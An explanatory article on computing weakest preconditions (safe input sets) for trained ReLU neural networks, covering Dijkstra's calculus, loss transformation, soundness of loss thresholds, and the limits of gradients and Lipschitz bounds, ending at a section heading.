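# Weakest preconditions for trained neural networks: finding the inputs guaranteed to satisfy a safety condition

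## Weakest preconditions and what they mean for a neural network

The weakest precondition of a program is the largest set of starting states from which the program is sure to finish with a desired condition true. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced it in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975) to reason backward from a desired result to the inputs that produce it. A trained neural network is also a program, and engineers who use one to control a robot or an aircraft usually have a safety condition on its outputs, such as never commanding more than a certain speed or never turning toward another plane. The weakest precondition is then the set of all inputs on which the network meets that condition.

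Knowing the set of safe inputs would let an operator use the network inside that set and switch to something simpler outside it. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026) point out in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* that many design and safety tasks need the complete set of inputs that meet a requirement, but that for an expressive trained network this set typically has no explicit form and takes a lot of computation to recover. Training already sends information backward from a loss at the output to the earlier layers, which raises the question of whether carrying a loss, or bounds on a loss, back to the input could also yield the safe set. Ordinary programs already have an exact backward method, which is the place to start.

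### Dijkstra's definition and rules

A state is an assignment of values to a program's variables. A condition such as x ≥ 0 can be treated as the set of states that satisfy it. A precondition is a condition on the initial state, and a postcondition is a condition on the final state. Dijkstra wrote wp(S, R) for the weakest precondition of a program S with respect to a postcondition R. It holds in exactly those initial states from which S is guaranteed to terminate in a state satisfying R. "Weakest" means least restrictive, since a weaker condition admits more states.

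Three rules are enough for a program without loops.

- **Assignment.** wp(x := E, R) is R with the expression E written in place of every x.
- **Sequence.** wp(S1; S2, R) = wp(S1, wp(S2, R)). The last statement comes first, and its weakest precondition becomes the postcondition of the statement before it.
- **Conditional.** wp(if B then S else T, R) holds when B implies wp(S, R) and not-B implies wp(T, R). Whichever branch runs has to end in R.

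Dijkstra stated the conditional rule for a more general construct with any number of guarded branches. Several guards may be true at once, and the machine may run any branch whose guard is true. A network needs only the two-branch version.

Take this program, with the postcondition y ≥ 0:

```
t := 2x − 1
if t < 0 then t := 0
y := 3 − t
```

The calculation works backward from the last line. For y ≥ 0 to hold after that line, 3 − t ≥ 0 must hold before it, which means t ≤ 3. This is the postcondition of the middle line. If t is negative, the middle line sets it to 0, which satisfies t ≤ 3, so every negative t is acceptable. If t is zero or more, the line leaves it unchanged, so t ≤ 3 must already hold. Together, the two cases give t ≤ 3 again. The first line sets t to 2x − 1, so the condition on the input is 2x − 1 ≤ 3, or x ≤ 2.

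So the weakest precondition is x ≤ 2. At x = 2 the program ends with y = 0, which just passes, and at x = 2.5 it ends with y = −1, which fails. This condition covers infinitely many inputs, and finding it did not require running the program.

Dijkstra meant the calculus mainly for writing programs. To set m to the larger of x and y, he tried the statement m := x, computed its weakest precondition for the postcondition "m is the maximum", and found that it simplifies to x ≥ y. He then used x ≥ y as the guard under which the program runs m := x. Another law of the calculus helps with safety conditions made of several parts: wp(S, P and Q) holds exactly when wp(S, P) and wp(S, Q) both hold. An engineer with five inequalities to satisfy can therefore find the set of inputs that guarantees each one and intersect the five sets.

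### Sufficient, necessary and weakest

For the program above, x ≤ 0 is a *sufficient* precondition because every input that meets it leads to y ≥ 0, but it leaves out some good inputs, such as x = 1. The condition x ≤ 5 is *necessary* because every input that leads to y ≥ 0 meets it, but it also lets in bad inputs, such as x = 4. Only x ≤ 2 is both sufficient and necessary.

*Access Hoare Logic* (Beckmann and Setzer, 2025) compares sufficient and necessary preconditions. A precondition P is sufficient for a postcondition Q if P(s) implies Q(s′) whenever a program C takes state s to state s′. It is necessary if Q(s′) implies P(s) for all such pairs. In Hoare logic, the older system for proving programs correct, {P} C {Q} means that P is sufficient for Q. Both definitions allow useless preconditions, since "false", which no state meets, is always sufficient, and "true", which every state meets,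 is always necessary.

Beckmann and Setzer's hotel lock example shows why the difference matters. The lock stores one electronic key. A guest's card carries two, the previous guest's key and a fresh one, and the door should open only if one of them matches the lock. The last statement of the program, "grant access", is ambiguous, and a compiler could place it either inside one branch of a conditional or after the whole conditional. A matching key is sufficient for the door to open on both readings, so sufficiency could be proved for either version. But if "grant access" comes after the conditional, the door opens for every card, and a matching key is no longer necessary.

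Dijkstra described Hoare's preconditions as sufficient and his own as "necessary and sufficient". Beckmann and Setzer prove that the weakest sufficient precondition and the strongest necessary one coincide on all states where the program terminates.

### A ReLU network as a program without loops

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, treats a neural network as a graph of simple operations with no cycles, which one can write out as a list of assignments. In a feedforward network the operations come in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector:

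z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾ h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾

and then applies an activation function to each entry. In a ReLU network that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so h⁽ⁱ⁾ = ReLU(z⁽ⁱ⁾). The input is h⁽⁰⁾ = x, and the last layer usually omits the activation. Training has already fixed all the weights and constants, so the input is the only thing that varies.

Dijkstra's calculus has a rule for every piece of this. The matrix step is an assignment, and ReLU is the conditional "if z < 0 then 0, else z". The three-line program above is a ReLU network with a single hidden unit, y = 3 − ReLU(2x − 1).

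Loops make weakest preconditions hard in theory, and a feedforward network has none. Computing the weakest precondition of a loop is undecidable, as *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning* (2025) notes, and someone has to supply a loop invariant, a property that stays true through every iteration. Finding invariants is still a research problem. In *INVWEAVER*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026) have a language model propose them and use weakest preconditions to work out what is missing when a proof fails. Their tool solves 72 of 82 benchmark problems with several loops, 32 more than the best earlier tool. Even recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, avoid most of this difficulty, because the length of the input fixes the number of steps and one can write them all out.

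A feedforward network also avoids two complications in defining the weakest precondition, because it makes no arbitrary choices and always terminates. For a program that makes arbitrary choices, the definition must specify whether every possible run has to satisfy the postcondition or only one. For a program that may run forever, it must specify whether a run that never ends counts as a failure. *A Taxonomy of Hoare-Like Logics* (Verscht and Kaminski, 2024) sorts the initial states of such programs into seven classes of behaviour. Without arbitrary choice there are three: the program ends in a state that satisfies the postcondition, ends in one that violates it, or never ends. Only the first two are possible for a feedforward network, so the competing definitions agree.

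The weakest precondition then takes a very simple form. Write the network as f, a chain of layers f₁, f₂, …, f_L, and let Y be the set of safe outputs. The postcondition is y ∈ Y. Substituting the last layer gives f_L(h) ∈ Y, where h stands for the values that enter that layer, substituting the layer before it gives f_L(f_{L−1}(h)) ∈ Y with h now one layer earlier, and so on until only the input is left:

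wp(f, Y) = {x ∈ X : f(x) ∈ Y}

Mathematicians call this set the *preimage* of Y under f. *Comparing Weakest Precondition and Weakest Liberal Precondition* (2015) gives the one-step version, where the weakest precondition of x := f(x) for a condition φ is φ(f(x)). *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) defines a network's weakest precondition by the full formula. The set X is the domain of interest. The paper gives the example of a network that predicts cancer risk from age and family history. The network will return an answer for a 1,000-year-old patient, but the analysis doesn't need to include that input.

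Y is usually a set of linear inequalities. For a classifier with four classes, "the network picks class 1" means y₁ ≥ y₂, y₁ ≥ y₃ and y₁ ≥ y₄. One extra layer can combine these inequalities into a single number, a margin that shows whether the condition holds, as in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025). The next section discusses how *Neural Nets via Forward State Transformation and Backward Loss Transformation* (Jacobs and Sprunger, 2018) carries real-valued conditions of this kind backward.

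The formula for wp(f, Y) is exact, but it does little more than restate the network. We can test whether a given input belongs to the set by running the network on it, but the formula doesn't give us a shape that we could draw, measure or search. Computing that shape exactly is possible, unlike for programs in general, but Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) note in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* that it is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting every solution to a logical puzzle when finding even one is already difficult.

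One solution is to change the network. Hess and Feuerriegel build a predictor from components whose safe sets are ellipsoids, so that each of its preimages is a finite union of ellipsoids by design. This requires choosing the architecture before training, so it doesn't help with a network already trained in the usual way. They also caution that, with any method, a preimage can be exact for the learned function even if that function models the world incorrectly.

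### Why a guarantee needs an inner approximation

If the exact set costs too much, one has to settle for a set that is close to it, and the direction of the error matters. An *inner approximation* is a set contained in the true one. An *outer approximation* is a set that contains the true one. (Much of the literature says under- and over-approximation.)

Suppose a monitor lets the network act whenever the input lies in some stored set S. If S is an inner approximation of the weakest precondition, every input the monitor accepts leads to a safe output. The monitor will also reject some safe inputs, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. If S is an outer approximation, it may contain inputs with unsafe outputs, and the monitor will accept those too. An outer approximation guarantees only that inputs outside it are unsafe. A method is *sound* here if it never calls an input safe when the output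 violates the postcondition, so sound methods produce inner approximations.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, though, because the empty set always qualifies as a precondition, as Sotoudeh and Thakur observe. A monitor built on the empty set would never let the network act, so people also measure how much of the true set an inner approximation recovers. Clement and colleagues describe a family of methods that return a finite collection of polytopes (regions with flat sides) lying inside the preimage and filling at least a chosen fraction c of its volume. Some of these methods are probabilistic and achieve this only with a stated confidence, which is a weaker guarantee than soundness.

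Other tasks need an approximation in the opposite direction. Clement and colleagues train a network to mark out the states from which a control system stays safe, and they look for states where the current version is wrong to use as training examples. Their regions must cover all of these errors but may also include other states. They check every sampled state before training on it, so a region that is too large only wastes samples, whereas one that is too small would leave errors uncorrected. The final guarantee still comes from a separate formal verification step.

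### The forward question is a containment question

In most work on neural network verification, the engineer first picks a region C of inputs, often a box with a lower and an upper limit on each input, and then asks whether f(x) is safe for every x in C. A well-known test case is a network for aircraft collision avoidance, which scores each possible manoeuvre and picks the one with the lowest score. In one property that Albarghouthi describes, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500 if the intruding aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and much slower than the network's own aircraft. The distance and speed limits are the precondition, and the limit on the score is the postcondition.

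To say that every input in C has a safe output is to say that C lies inside the weakest precondition:

f(C) ⊆ Y if and only if C ⊆ wp(f, Y)

The equivalence holds for programs in general. *Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs* (2020) treats "pre implies wp(Prog, post)" and the Hoare triple {pre} Prog {post} as two notations for one claim. Verscht and Kaminski add that it is enough to push the input set forward through the first half of a program, pull the postcondition back through the second half, and check that the first resulting set lies inside the second.

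*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contrasts standard verification, which returns yes or no for a given C, with describing the preimage itself. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, one bad input in C, but doesn't show whether the rest of C is fine or nearly all of it is bad. An inner approximation of the preimage at least shows how much of C is provably safe. The paper's example is a small network that assigns a vehicle to one of four parking lots. The claim to check is that the network picks the first lot on at least 90% of the area that belongs to that lot.

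A forward check also covers only the regions someone thinks to check. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed exact weakest preconditions for a collision-avoidance network on two-dimensional slices of its input space and plotted the network's advice for each position of the intruder. Most of the advice looked reasonable, but in a band of positions behind and to the left, the network advised a weak left turn, which would take the aircraft toward the intruder. A forward check would have caught this only if someone had chosen a box that overlapped the band.

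*Robustness certification*, the most studied kind of verification, is the forward question with C a small ball around one input. Albarghouthi's example is a greyscale image c of a handwritten digit, with 784 pixels whose values run from 0 to 1. C contains every image in which each pixel is within 0.1 of its value in c, and the postcondition is that the network gives the same label as it gives to c. A certificate establishes that this ball fits inside the weakest precondition of that label. The radius of the largest ball that fits is the distance from c to the nearest change of label, but it doesn't describe the region further out. A certificate also doesn't show that the label is right, since the network could give the same wrong label to every image in the ball.

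### An example network

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to work through by hand, and it will serve as the test case for each method in turn. The inputs x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], and the network is

```
a := x₁ + x₂
b := x₁ − x₂
y := 1 − ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)
```

with postcondition y ≥ 0.

At the input (0.2, 0.4), a = 0.6 and b = −0.2. The second ReLU outputs 0, so y = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the input is safe. At (0.8, 0.1), a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, so y = 1 − 0.9 − 0.7 = −0.6, and the input is unsafe, although subtracting either ReLU's output alone would have satisfied the condition.

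Robustness near the safe input is just as easy to check. If each coordinate of (0.2, 0.4) can move by up to 0.1, then a stays between 0.4 and 0.8 and b stays between −0.4 and 0. ReLU(b) is therefore 0, and y never falls below 0.2, so the whole square of inputs lies inside the weakest precondition.

For the weakest precondition itself, substitution gives

max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1

within the square [−1, 1]². This is correct, and it is still the network in another notation. To turn it into an explicit region one has to deal with the two max terms, which a later section does by splitting on every ReLU.

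## Turning a safety condition into a loss and carrying it backward

Dijkstra's rules carry a true-or-false condition backward through a program. Training instead uses a loss, a number that gets larger as the output gets worse. With small changes, the rules also work for numbers, and they show exactly when a low loss at the output guarantees that an input is safe.

### Weakest preconditions for quantities

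Let q be a quantity evaluated at the end of a program S, such as the final value of y. The *quantitative weakest precondition* wp(S, q) assigns to each initial state the value q will have after S runs. A true-or-false condition is the special case where q is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. In *Quantitative Strongest Post*, Zhang and Kaminski (2022) build on this by defining its reverse, which recovers the value a quantity had before the program reached a given final state.

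In *Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs*, Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan keep Dijkstra's rules for assignment and sequence, with q in place of the postcondition. Only the rule for the conditional looks different:

wp(if B then S else T, q) = [B]·wp(S, q) + [not B]·wp(T, q)

Here [B] is 1 if B is true and 0 if false, so the rule gives the value from whichever branch runs.

The earlier three-line program sets t to 2x − 1, resets t to 0 if it is negative, and then sets y to 3 − t. If q is y, carrying it back through the last line gives 3 − t. Carrying that back through the conditional gives [t < 0]·3 + [t ≥ 0]·(3 − t), which equals 3 − ReLU(t), and the first line turns this into 3 − ReLU(2x − 1). The result is at least zero exactly when x ≤ 2, the weakest precondition found before.

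McIver and Morgan use numbers because their programs can make random choices. If a program runs S with probability p and T otherwise, its wp for q is p·wp(S, q) + (1 − p)·wp(T, q). This is the *expected* final value of q, called the weakest preexpectation. *Aiming Low Is Harder* (Hark, Kaminski and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that adds 5 to b with probability 4/5 and otherwise sets b to 10. The expected final value of b is 4/5·(b + 5) + 1/5·10 = 4b/5 + 6. Starting from b = 10 this is 14, although every run ends with b equal to either 15 or 10.

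Quantities are useful without coin flips too. *Weakest Precondition Reasoning*, a thesis chapter on Dijkstra's calculus, generalises it to quantities for ordinary programs and leaves probability for later. What matters for a neural network is that each initial state leads to one final state. That takes a little more than the usual definition of "deterministic". Batz, Biskup and colleagues (2023), in *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis*, call a program deterministic if no two guards of a conditional can be true at once, which still allows coin flips. A feedforward network has neither overlapping guards nor coin flips, so the expected value of q is simply its value. If N is the function from initial to final states, then

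wp(N, q)(x) = q(N(x)), or in short wp(N, q) = q∘N

where ∘ means applying N first and then q. Having only one final state also removes a restriction. Hark and colleagues allow only non-negative quantities, because quantities of both signs need more machinery: an average over infinitely many outcomes can come out as infinity minus infinity. With one outcome there is nothing to average, so a loss can be negative.

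### Carrying a loss back through a network

Jacobs and Sprunger apply this idea to neural networks. Their states are vectors of neuron values, and a loss L takes the place of the postcondition. They build the training target t into the loss, so that the common choice L(y) = ½ Σ (yᵢ − tᵢ)² depends on the output y alone. A layer ℓ turns a loss L on its outputs into the loss L∘ℓ on its inputs. For a network N (the function called f above) with layers ℓ₁ to ℓₘ, they repeat this step from the last layer to the first:

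L → L∘ℓₘ → L∘ℓₘ∘ℓₘ₋₁ → … → L∘ℓₘ∘…∘ℓ₁ = L∘N

Their Lemma 3.2 shows that the loss L of the output N(x) equals the transformed loss L∘N of the input x. The proof takes a few lines because both sides equal L(N(x)).

Their worked example has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. The input (0.05, 0.1) produces hidden values of about (0.593, 0.597) and outputs of about (0.751, 0.773). The target is (0.01, 0.99), so the squared-error loss at the output is about 0.298. Carrying this loss back through the last layer gives a function of the hidden values that equals about 0.298 at (0.593, 0.597). Carrying it back through the first layer gives a function of the input that equals about 0.298 at (0.05, 0.1).

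Jacobs and Sprunger use the transformed loss to describe training, where the example is fixed and the weights change. Finding a safety region instead means fixing the weights and varying the input. Training also needs the derivative of the loss, which they call "erosion", so they require differentiable activation functions. Loss transformation needs no derivative, so it also works for ReLU.

### When a low loss guarantees safety

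The lemma holds for any L at all, including functions that have nothing to do with safety. A threshold provides the link to a postcondition. Let Y be the set of safe outputs, and suppose that every output with L(y) ≤ c is in Y. Take any input x with L(N(x)) ≤ c. Its output N(x) has a loss of at most c, so N(x) is in Y, and x belongs to the weakest precondition. Therefore

{x ∈ X : (L∘N)(x) ≤ c} ⊆ wp(N, Y)

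If every output with a loss of at most c is safe, the inputs with L∘N ≤ c are guaranteed safe and form an inner approximation of the weakest precondition. If every safe output also has a loss of at most c, these inputs are exactly the weakest precondition. If every safe output has a loss of at most c but some unsafe outputs do too, the inputs with L∘N ≤ c form an outer approximation and are not guaranteed safe.

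The set on the left is the exact preimage of the outputs with L(y) ≤ c, so the only safe inputs it leaves out are those whose outputs have a loss above c. How tight the guarantee is therefore depends only on L and c.

In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) look for the same two implications in losses that software generates from a logical specification. Such a loss is sound if a low value guarantees that the network meets the specification, and complete if a network that meets the specification always gets a low value. They call a loss adequate if it has both properties.

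### Choosing the loss

The most direct choice is a negative margin. A margin is a number that is at least zero exactly when the postcondition holds, so its negative, with threshold 0, gives the exact weakest precondition. In the two-input example, y = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the postcondition is y ≥ 0. The loss is −y, and the transformed loss is

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1

This is −0.4 at the safe input (0.2, 0.4) and 0.6 at the unsafe input (0.8, 0.1).

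If the postcondition consists of several inequalities that must all hold, its loss can be the maximum of their losses, which is at most zero exactly when each of them is. For a classifier that should pick class 1 of four, the loss is max(y₂ − y₁, y₃ − y₁, y₄ − y₁). Adding the losses would be unsound, because losses of −3 and 2 sum to −1 even though the inequality with loss 2 fails. If only one of several conditions has to hold, the loss can be the minimum instead. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, prove that a formula in their logic, with maximum for "and" and minimum for "or", is true exactly when its loss is at most zero.

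DL2, an earlier system for training networks on logical constraints, does add the losses for the parts of an "and", but it first replaces negative values with zero. According to *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023), DL2 translates x ≤ y into max(x − y, 0), "and" into a sum and "or" into a product. The result is zero exactly when the constraint holds, so the threshold 0 is exact here too. Capucci and colleagues consider this of little use, since the loss in practice is never exactly zero. Their objection is fair for training, where the loss combines many examples, but it matters less for a region of inputs, because the DL2 loss is zero at each safe input. However, since it is zero at all of them, it doesn't show how close a safe input is to the edge of the safe set, as a margin would.

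Only one term affects the result of a maximum or minimum, so the others get no training signal. Flinkow and colleagues therefore train with smooth versions. For "and" they use (1/p)·ln(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ), which approaches max(a, b) as p grows. It is always above the maximum, so the threshold 0 remains sound and is only a little too strict. Their smooth "or", −(1/p)·ln(e⁻ᵖᵃ + e⁻ᵖᵇ), is always below the minimum, so the threshold 0 is unsound. For example, when p = 5 and a = b = 0.1, neither condition holds, but the smooth "or" is about −0.04. The smooth "or" is never more than (ln 2)/p below the minimum, so lowering the threshold to −(ln 2)/p makes it sound.

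Squared error measures the distance to a target, which may lie well inside the safe set. Suppose someone trained the example network toward the target 1, with L(y) = (y − 1)². A loss of at most 1 means that y lies between 0 and 2, so the output is safe. This network never outputs more than 1, so every safe output also has a loss of at most 1, and the threshold 1 gives the exact weakest precondition. For a network that can output 3, the same threshold would still be sound but would leave out that safe output. For the example network, a threshold of 0.25 is sound but too strict. It requires y ≥ 0.5, so it leaves out the safe input (0.2, 0.4), where y is 0.4 and the loss is 0.36. The resulting region has an area of about 1.94, compared with 2.75 for the weakest precondition. Its *coverage*, the volume of the inner approximation divided by the volume of the true set, is about 70%. A threshold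 of 4 is unsound because it admits the whole square of inputs, including the unsafe ones.

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss. The softmax function converts the scores y₁, …, yₖ into probabilities pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ), and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class. As *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) explains, a loss below ln 2, or about 0.69, means that the correct class has more than half of the probability, so the network must pick it. Apart from ties, a correct answer also requires a loss below ln 2 when there are two classes, but not when there are three or more. For example, if the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the first class is correct, the network picks the right class with a loss of 0.92.

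Raising the threshold doesn't fix this, because the probabilities 0.4, 0.59 and 0.01 give the same loss but the wrong answer. No threshold on cross-entropy is exact for three or more classes. To find the weakest precondition of a label, it is better to carry back the maximum of the score differences, even if the network was trained on cross-entropy.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Training usually minimises an average over many examples, whereas the threshold result applies to one input at a time. Suppose 999 inputs have a cross-entropy of 0.01 and one has a cross-entropy of 5. The average is 0.015, far below ln 2, but the network gives the correct class a probability of less than 1% on that one input. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the average does limit how many inputs can go wrong. The fraction with a loss of ln 2 or more is at most the average divided by ln 2, which is about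 2% here. But the average doesn't show which inputs those are, so it can't certify any particular one.

The largest loss is a better test than the average loss of whether every example is classified correctly. *Exploiting Subgradient Sparsity in Max-Plus Neural Networks* (2026) proves that if the maximum cross-entropy over the training set is below ln 2, the network classifies every training example correctly. With 60,000 examples, the average would have to be below about 0.00001 to guarantee the same result. Neither guarantee extends to the inputs between the examples.

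The calculus for programs takes a weighted average over random choices and the worst value over "demonic" choices, where an adversary picks the branch. In McIver and Morgan's example, one coin lands at random and an adversary then sets a second coin. The probability that the two match is zero, because the adversary can always make them differ. (*Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) instead assumes that choices favour the desired outcome, so it takes the best value.) A safety guarantee for a region must hold for whichever input an adversary picks, so it needs the largest loss anywhere in the region.

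Flinkow and colleagues used both kinds of loss in training. Their objective adds the average prediction loss to the worst logical loss within a small cube around each training example. They tested the result on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The postcondition required the correct class to keep the highest score when each pixel changes by up to 0.2. A network trained only for prediction classified 97.6% of the test images correctly, but the verifier found a violation within the cube around every image it checked. Training with the smooth loss raised the share of images proven robust to 46%, with large differences between runs, and accuracy was 96.1%.

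Even the worst loss in that objective is an estimate, because training searches the cube for a bad input and may miss it. The search gives only a lower bound on the worst loss, and a guarantee needs an upper bound. Gödel logic, one of the alternatives in the experiment, uses maximum and minimum directly. For networks trained with it, the search found no violation for 94.7% of the test images. The verifier then checked a random sample of the images, proved robustness for none of them and left fewer than 1% undecided.

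### Why one input is easy and a region is hard

Like the formula for wp(f, Y), L∘N is exact but contains the whole network. Testing one input takes only a forward pass. It is harder to describe all the inputs with L∘N ≤ c, or at least to bound the loss over a set of inputs. Testing a grid of points is infeasible for a large input. With just two values per pixel, a 784-pixel image has about 10²³⁶ combinations, and the inputs between grid points would still be untested.

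The adequacy theorem of Capucci and colleagues has the same limit. It gives every value of the loss a logical meaning at a single input, but it doesn't cover statements such as "for every perturbation in this box", because their logic can so far express "for all" only over finite sets. Flinkow and colleagues also don't prove a bound that would let someone infer verification results from the loss.

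Writing L∘N out case by case can produce exponentially many cases, as it can for ordinary programs. Basgöze, Batz and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams*, consider a program that goes through an array of n entries and, for each positive entry, flips a coin to decide whether to set x to 0. Existing tools represent its weakest preexpectation as a list of up to 2ⁿ cases. Their method uses a diagram that stores shared parts once. For this program the diagram grows only quadratically, because the result depends on how many entries are positive and not on which ones. Removing cases that can't occur shrank the diagram for another program from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723.

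A ReLU network has one conditional per ReLU, so 50 ReLUs allow up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) cases. Removing impossible cases should help here too. Sharing probably helps much less, because the weights differ from neuron to neuron and the cases rarely give the same result.

One can avoid the list of cases by giving up some precision. Hark and colleagues list monotonicity among the properties of wp, which means that if q ≤ r everywhere, then wp(S, q) ≤ wp(S, r). So after carrying the loss back through any layer, one can replace it with a simpler function that is at least as large everywhere, and continue. The resulting function U on the inputs is never below L∘N, so every input with U(x) ≤ c is safe. Methods that propagate linear bounds look for a linear U.

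### What an explicit region adds

If one forward pass is enough to test an input, an operator could run the network and check each output before acting on it. This is often the sensible choice for a postcondition that depends only on the output, but it doesn't help when the exact input is unknown or when someone must decide before the input exists.

Sensor error is the simplest case. If each coordinate of a reading may be off by up to 0.1, the true input can lie anywhere in a square around the reading, like the one around (0.2, 0.4) checked earlier, so a safe output for the reading doesn't guarantee a safe output for the true input. With an explicit region of safe inputs, one can check whether the square fits inside. If the region is a single polytope, checking the four corners is enough, because a polytope that contains the corners contains the whole square.

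Before any input arrives, a planner can treat the inequalities that define the region as constraints and choose a route on which the network's future inputs satisfy them. Without the inequalities, it would have to run the network along each candidate route, and it would still have tested only individual points.

In the example, the weakest precondition covers 2.75 of the square's 4 units of area, so an input drawn uniformly from the square has about a 69% chance of being safe. Random sampling could also estimate this probability, but with statistical error.

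Finally, the region can help verify the software around the network. By the sequence rule, the network's weakest precondition becomes the postcondition of the code that prepares its inputs. Suppose this code sets x₁ to u/2 and x₂ to 0 before it calls the example network. Substituting these values gives 2·ReLU(u/2) ≤ 1, or u ≤ 1, which an ordinary program verifier can check without analyzing the network. Capucci and colleagues describe a language called Vehicle that supports this combined reasoning. An engineer writes the specification once, and Vehicle translates it into a loss for training, queries for a network verifier, and code for interactive theorem provers, which can check the rest of the system.

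## Why gradients and approximate inverses do not give a guaranteed region

Backpropagation computes only the derivative of the transformed loss L∘N at a single input, so it avoids the complexity of the full function and takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. That derivative describes how the loss responds to very small changes in the input, but it does not bound the loss at inputs farther away.

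### What backpropagation computes

Jacobs and Sprunger give a rule for carrying the derivative, or erosion, back through a layer. Write the layer as ℓ(h) = α(Wh + b), where α is the activation function. If L is a loss on the layer's outputs, the chain rule gives

(L∘ℓ)′(h) = (L′(ℓ(h)) ⊙ α′(Wh + b)) · W

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. So one takes the derivative at the layer's output, multiplies each entry by the slope of that neuron's activation, and multiplies the result by the weight matrix. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when its input is positive and 0 when its input is negative.

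The example network is y = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with loss −y. At the input (0.4, 0), both ReLUs receive 0.4. The derivative of the loss with respect to the ReLU outputs is (1, 1). Both slopes are 1, so the derivative with respect to the ReLU inputs is also (1, 1). Multiplying this by the weight matrix, whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1), gives (2, 0). Near this input, the loss therefore rises twice as fast as x₁ and doesn't change with x₂. The gradient of y is (−2, 0).

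Every step of this calculation uses the value of h at that layer, so it requires a forward pass first. Loss transformation doesn't, because L∘ℓ is defined for every possible h. Jacobs and Sprunger consider loss transformation the more fundamental operation, partly because differentiating the transformed loss gives the erosion. Recovering the loss from its derivative would require the derivative at every input and the loss at one of them, but backpropagation gives the derivative at only one input. That is enough for training, where the optimizer takes a small step and then computes a new derivative.

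### Extrapolating from one gradient

At (0.4, 0) the output is y = 0.2. The gradient there gives the linear estimate y ≈ 0.2 − 2(x₁ − 0.4) = 1 − 2x₁, which is at least zero for every input with x₁ ≤ 0.5. But at (0.4, 0.8) the ReLUs receive 1.2 and −0.4, so y = 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the input is unsafe. The effects of x₂ on y through the two ReLUs cancel while both are on, but moving x₂ from 0 to 0.8 turns one off, after which increasing x₂ lowers y through the other.

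The gradient at (−0.5, 0) is even less informative. Both ReLUs are off there, so y = 1 and the gradient is zero. If we extrapolated from this point, we would conclude that the whole square of inputs is safe, but y = −1 at (1, 0).

The region x₁ ≤ 0.5 has an area of 3 units within the square, containing all 2.75 units of the weakest precondition and 0.25 units of unsafe inputs. It is an outer approximation because the example network subtracts two convex functions from 1, which makes y concave. A tangent to a concave function never lies below it, so extrapolation can only overestimate the margin. If the network added its ReLUs instead, y would be convex and the extrapolated region would be sound. Trained networks usually mix positive and negative weights, so their tangents lie above the function in some places and below it in others, and the extrapolated region may be neither an inner nor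 an outer approximation.

Gradients are more useful for finding unsafe inputs than for guaranteeing that a region is safe. At (0.4, 0), the loss grows with x₁, and a step in that direction reaches (0.6, 0), where one forward pass confirms the unsafe output y = −0.2. But a gradient search that starts at (−0.5, 0) cannot move, because the gradient there is zero.

### A limit on the slope gives a safe ball

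To guarantee a region, we need a limit on how fast the margin can fall anywhere in it. A *Lipschitz constant* of a function f is a number K such that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them. If the margin at x is m(x), then the margin at x′ is at least m(x) − K‖x − x′‖. It can't be negative as long as x′ is within a distance of m(x)/K. Every input in that ball is safe, so the ball is an inner approximation of the weakest precondition.

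For a ReLU network with one output, the smallest valid K is the length of the longest gradient among its linear pieces. The example network has four pieces, with gradients (−2, 0), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0), so K = 2. At (0.4, 0) the radius is 0.2/2 = 0.1, which is exactly the distance to the edge of the safe set at (0.5, 0). At (−0.5, 0) the radius is 1/2 = 0.5, but the nearest edge of the safe set is still (0.5, 0), which is 1 away. On the line between (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0), y stays at 1 until x₁ reaches 0 and then falls at the full rate of 2, but the radius is calculated as if y fell at that rate from the start.

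Together, these two balls cover about 30% of the weakest precondition. More balls would cover more of it, but the number needed can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

For classifiers, *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the radius as the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2·K, where K now limits how far the whole vector of scores can move. The √2 allows for a perturbation that both lowers the winning score and raises the runner-up. Once K is known, computing the certificate takes a single forward pass. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes a version with a separate constant for the margin between each pair of classes.

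The certificate is sound only if K is an upper bound. Computing gradients at many inputs and taking the length of the longest one gives a lower bound, because the gradient may be longer somewhere between the samples. In the example network, someone who sampled only inputs near (−0.5, 0) would get K = 0 and conclude that every input is safe.

### Why the constant is loose in deep networks

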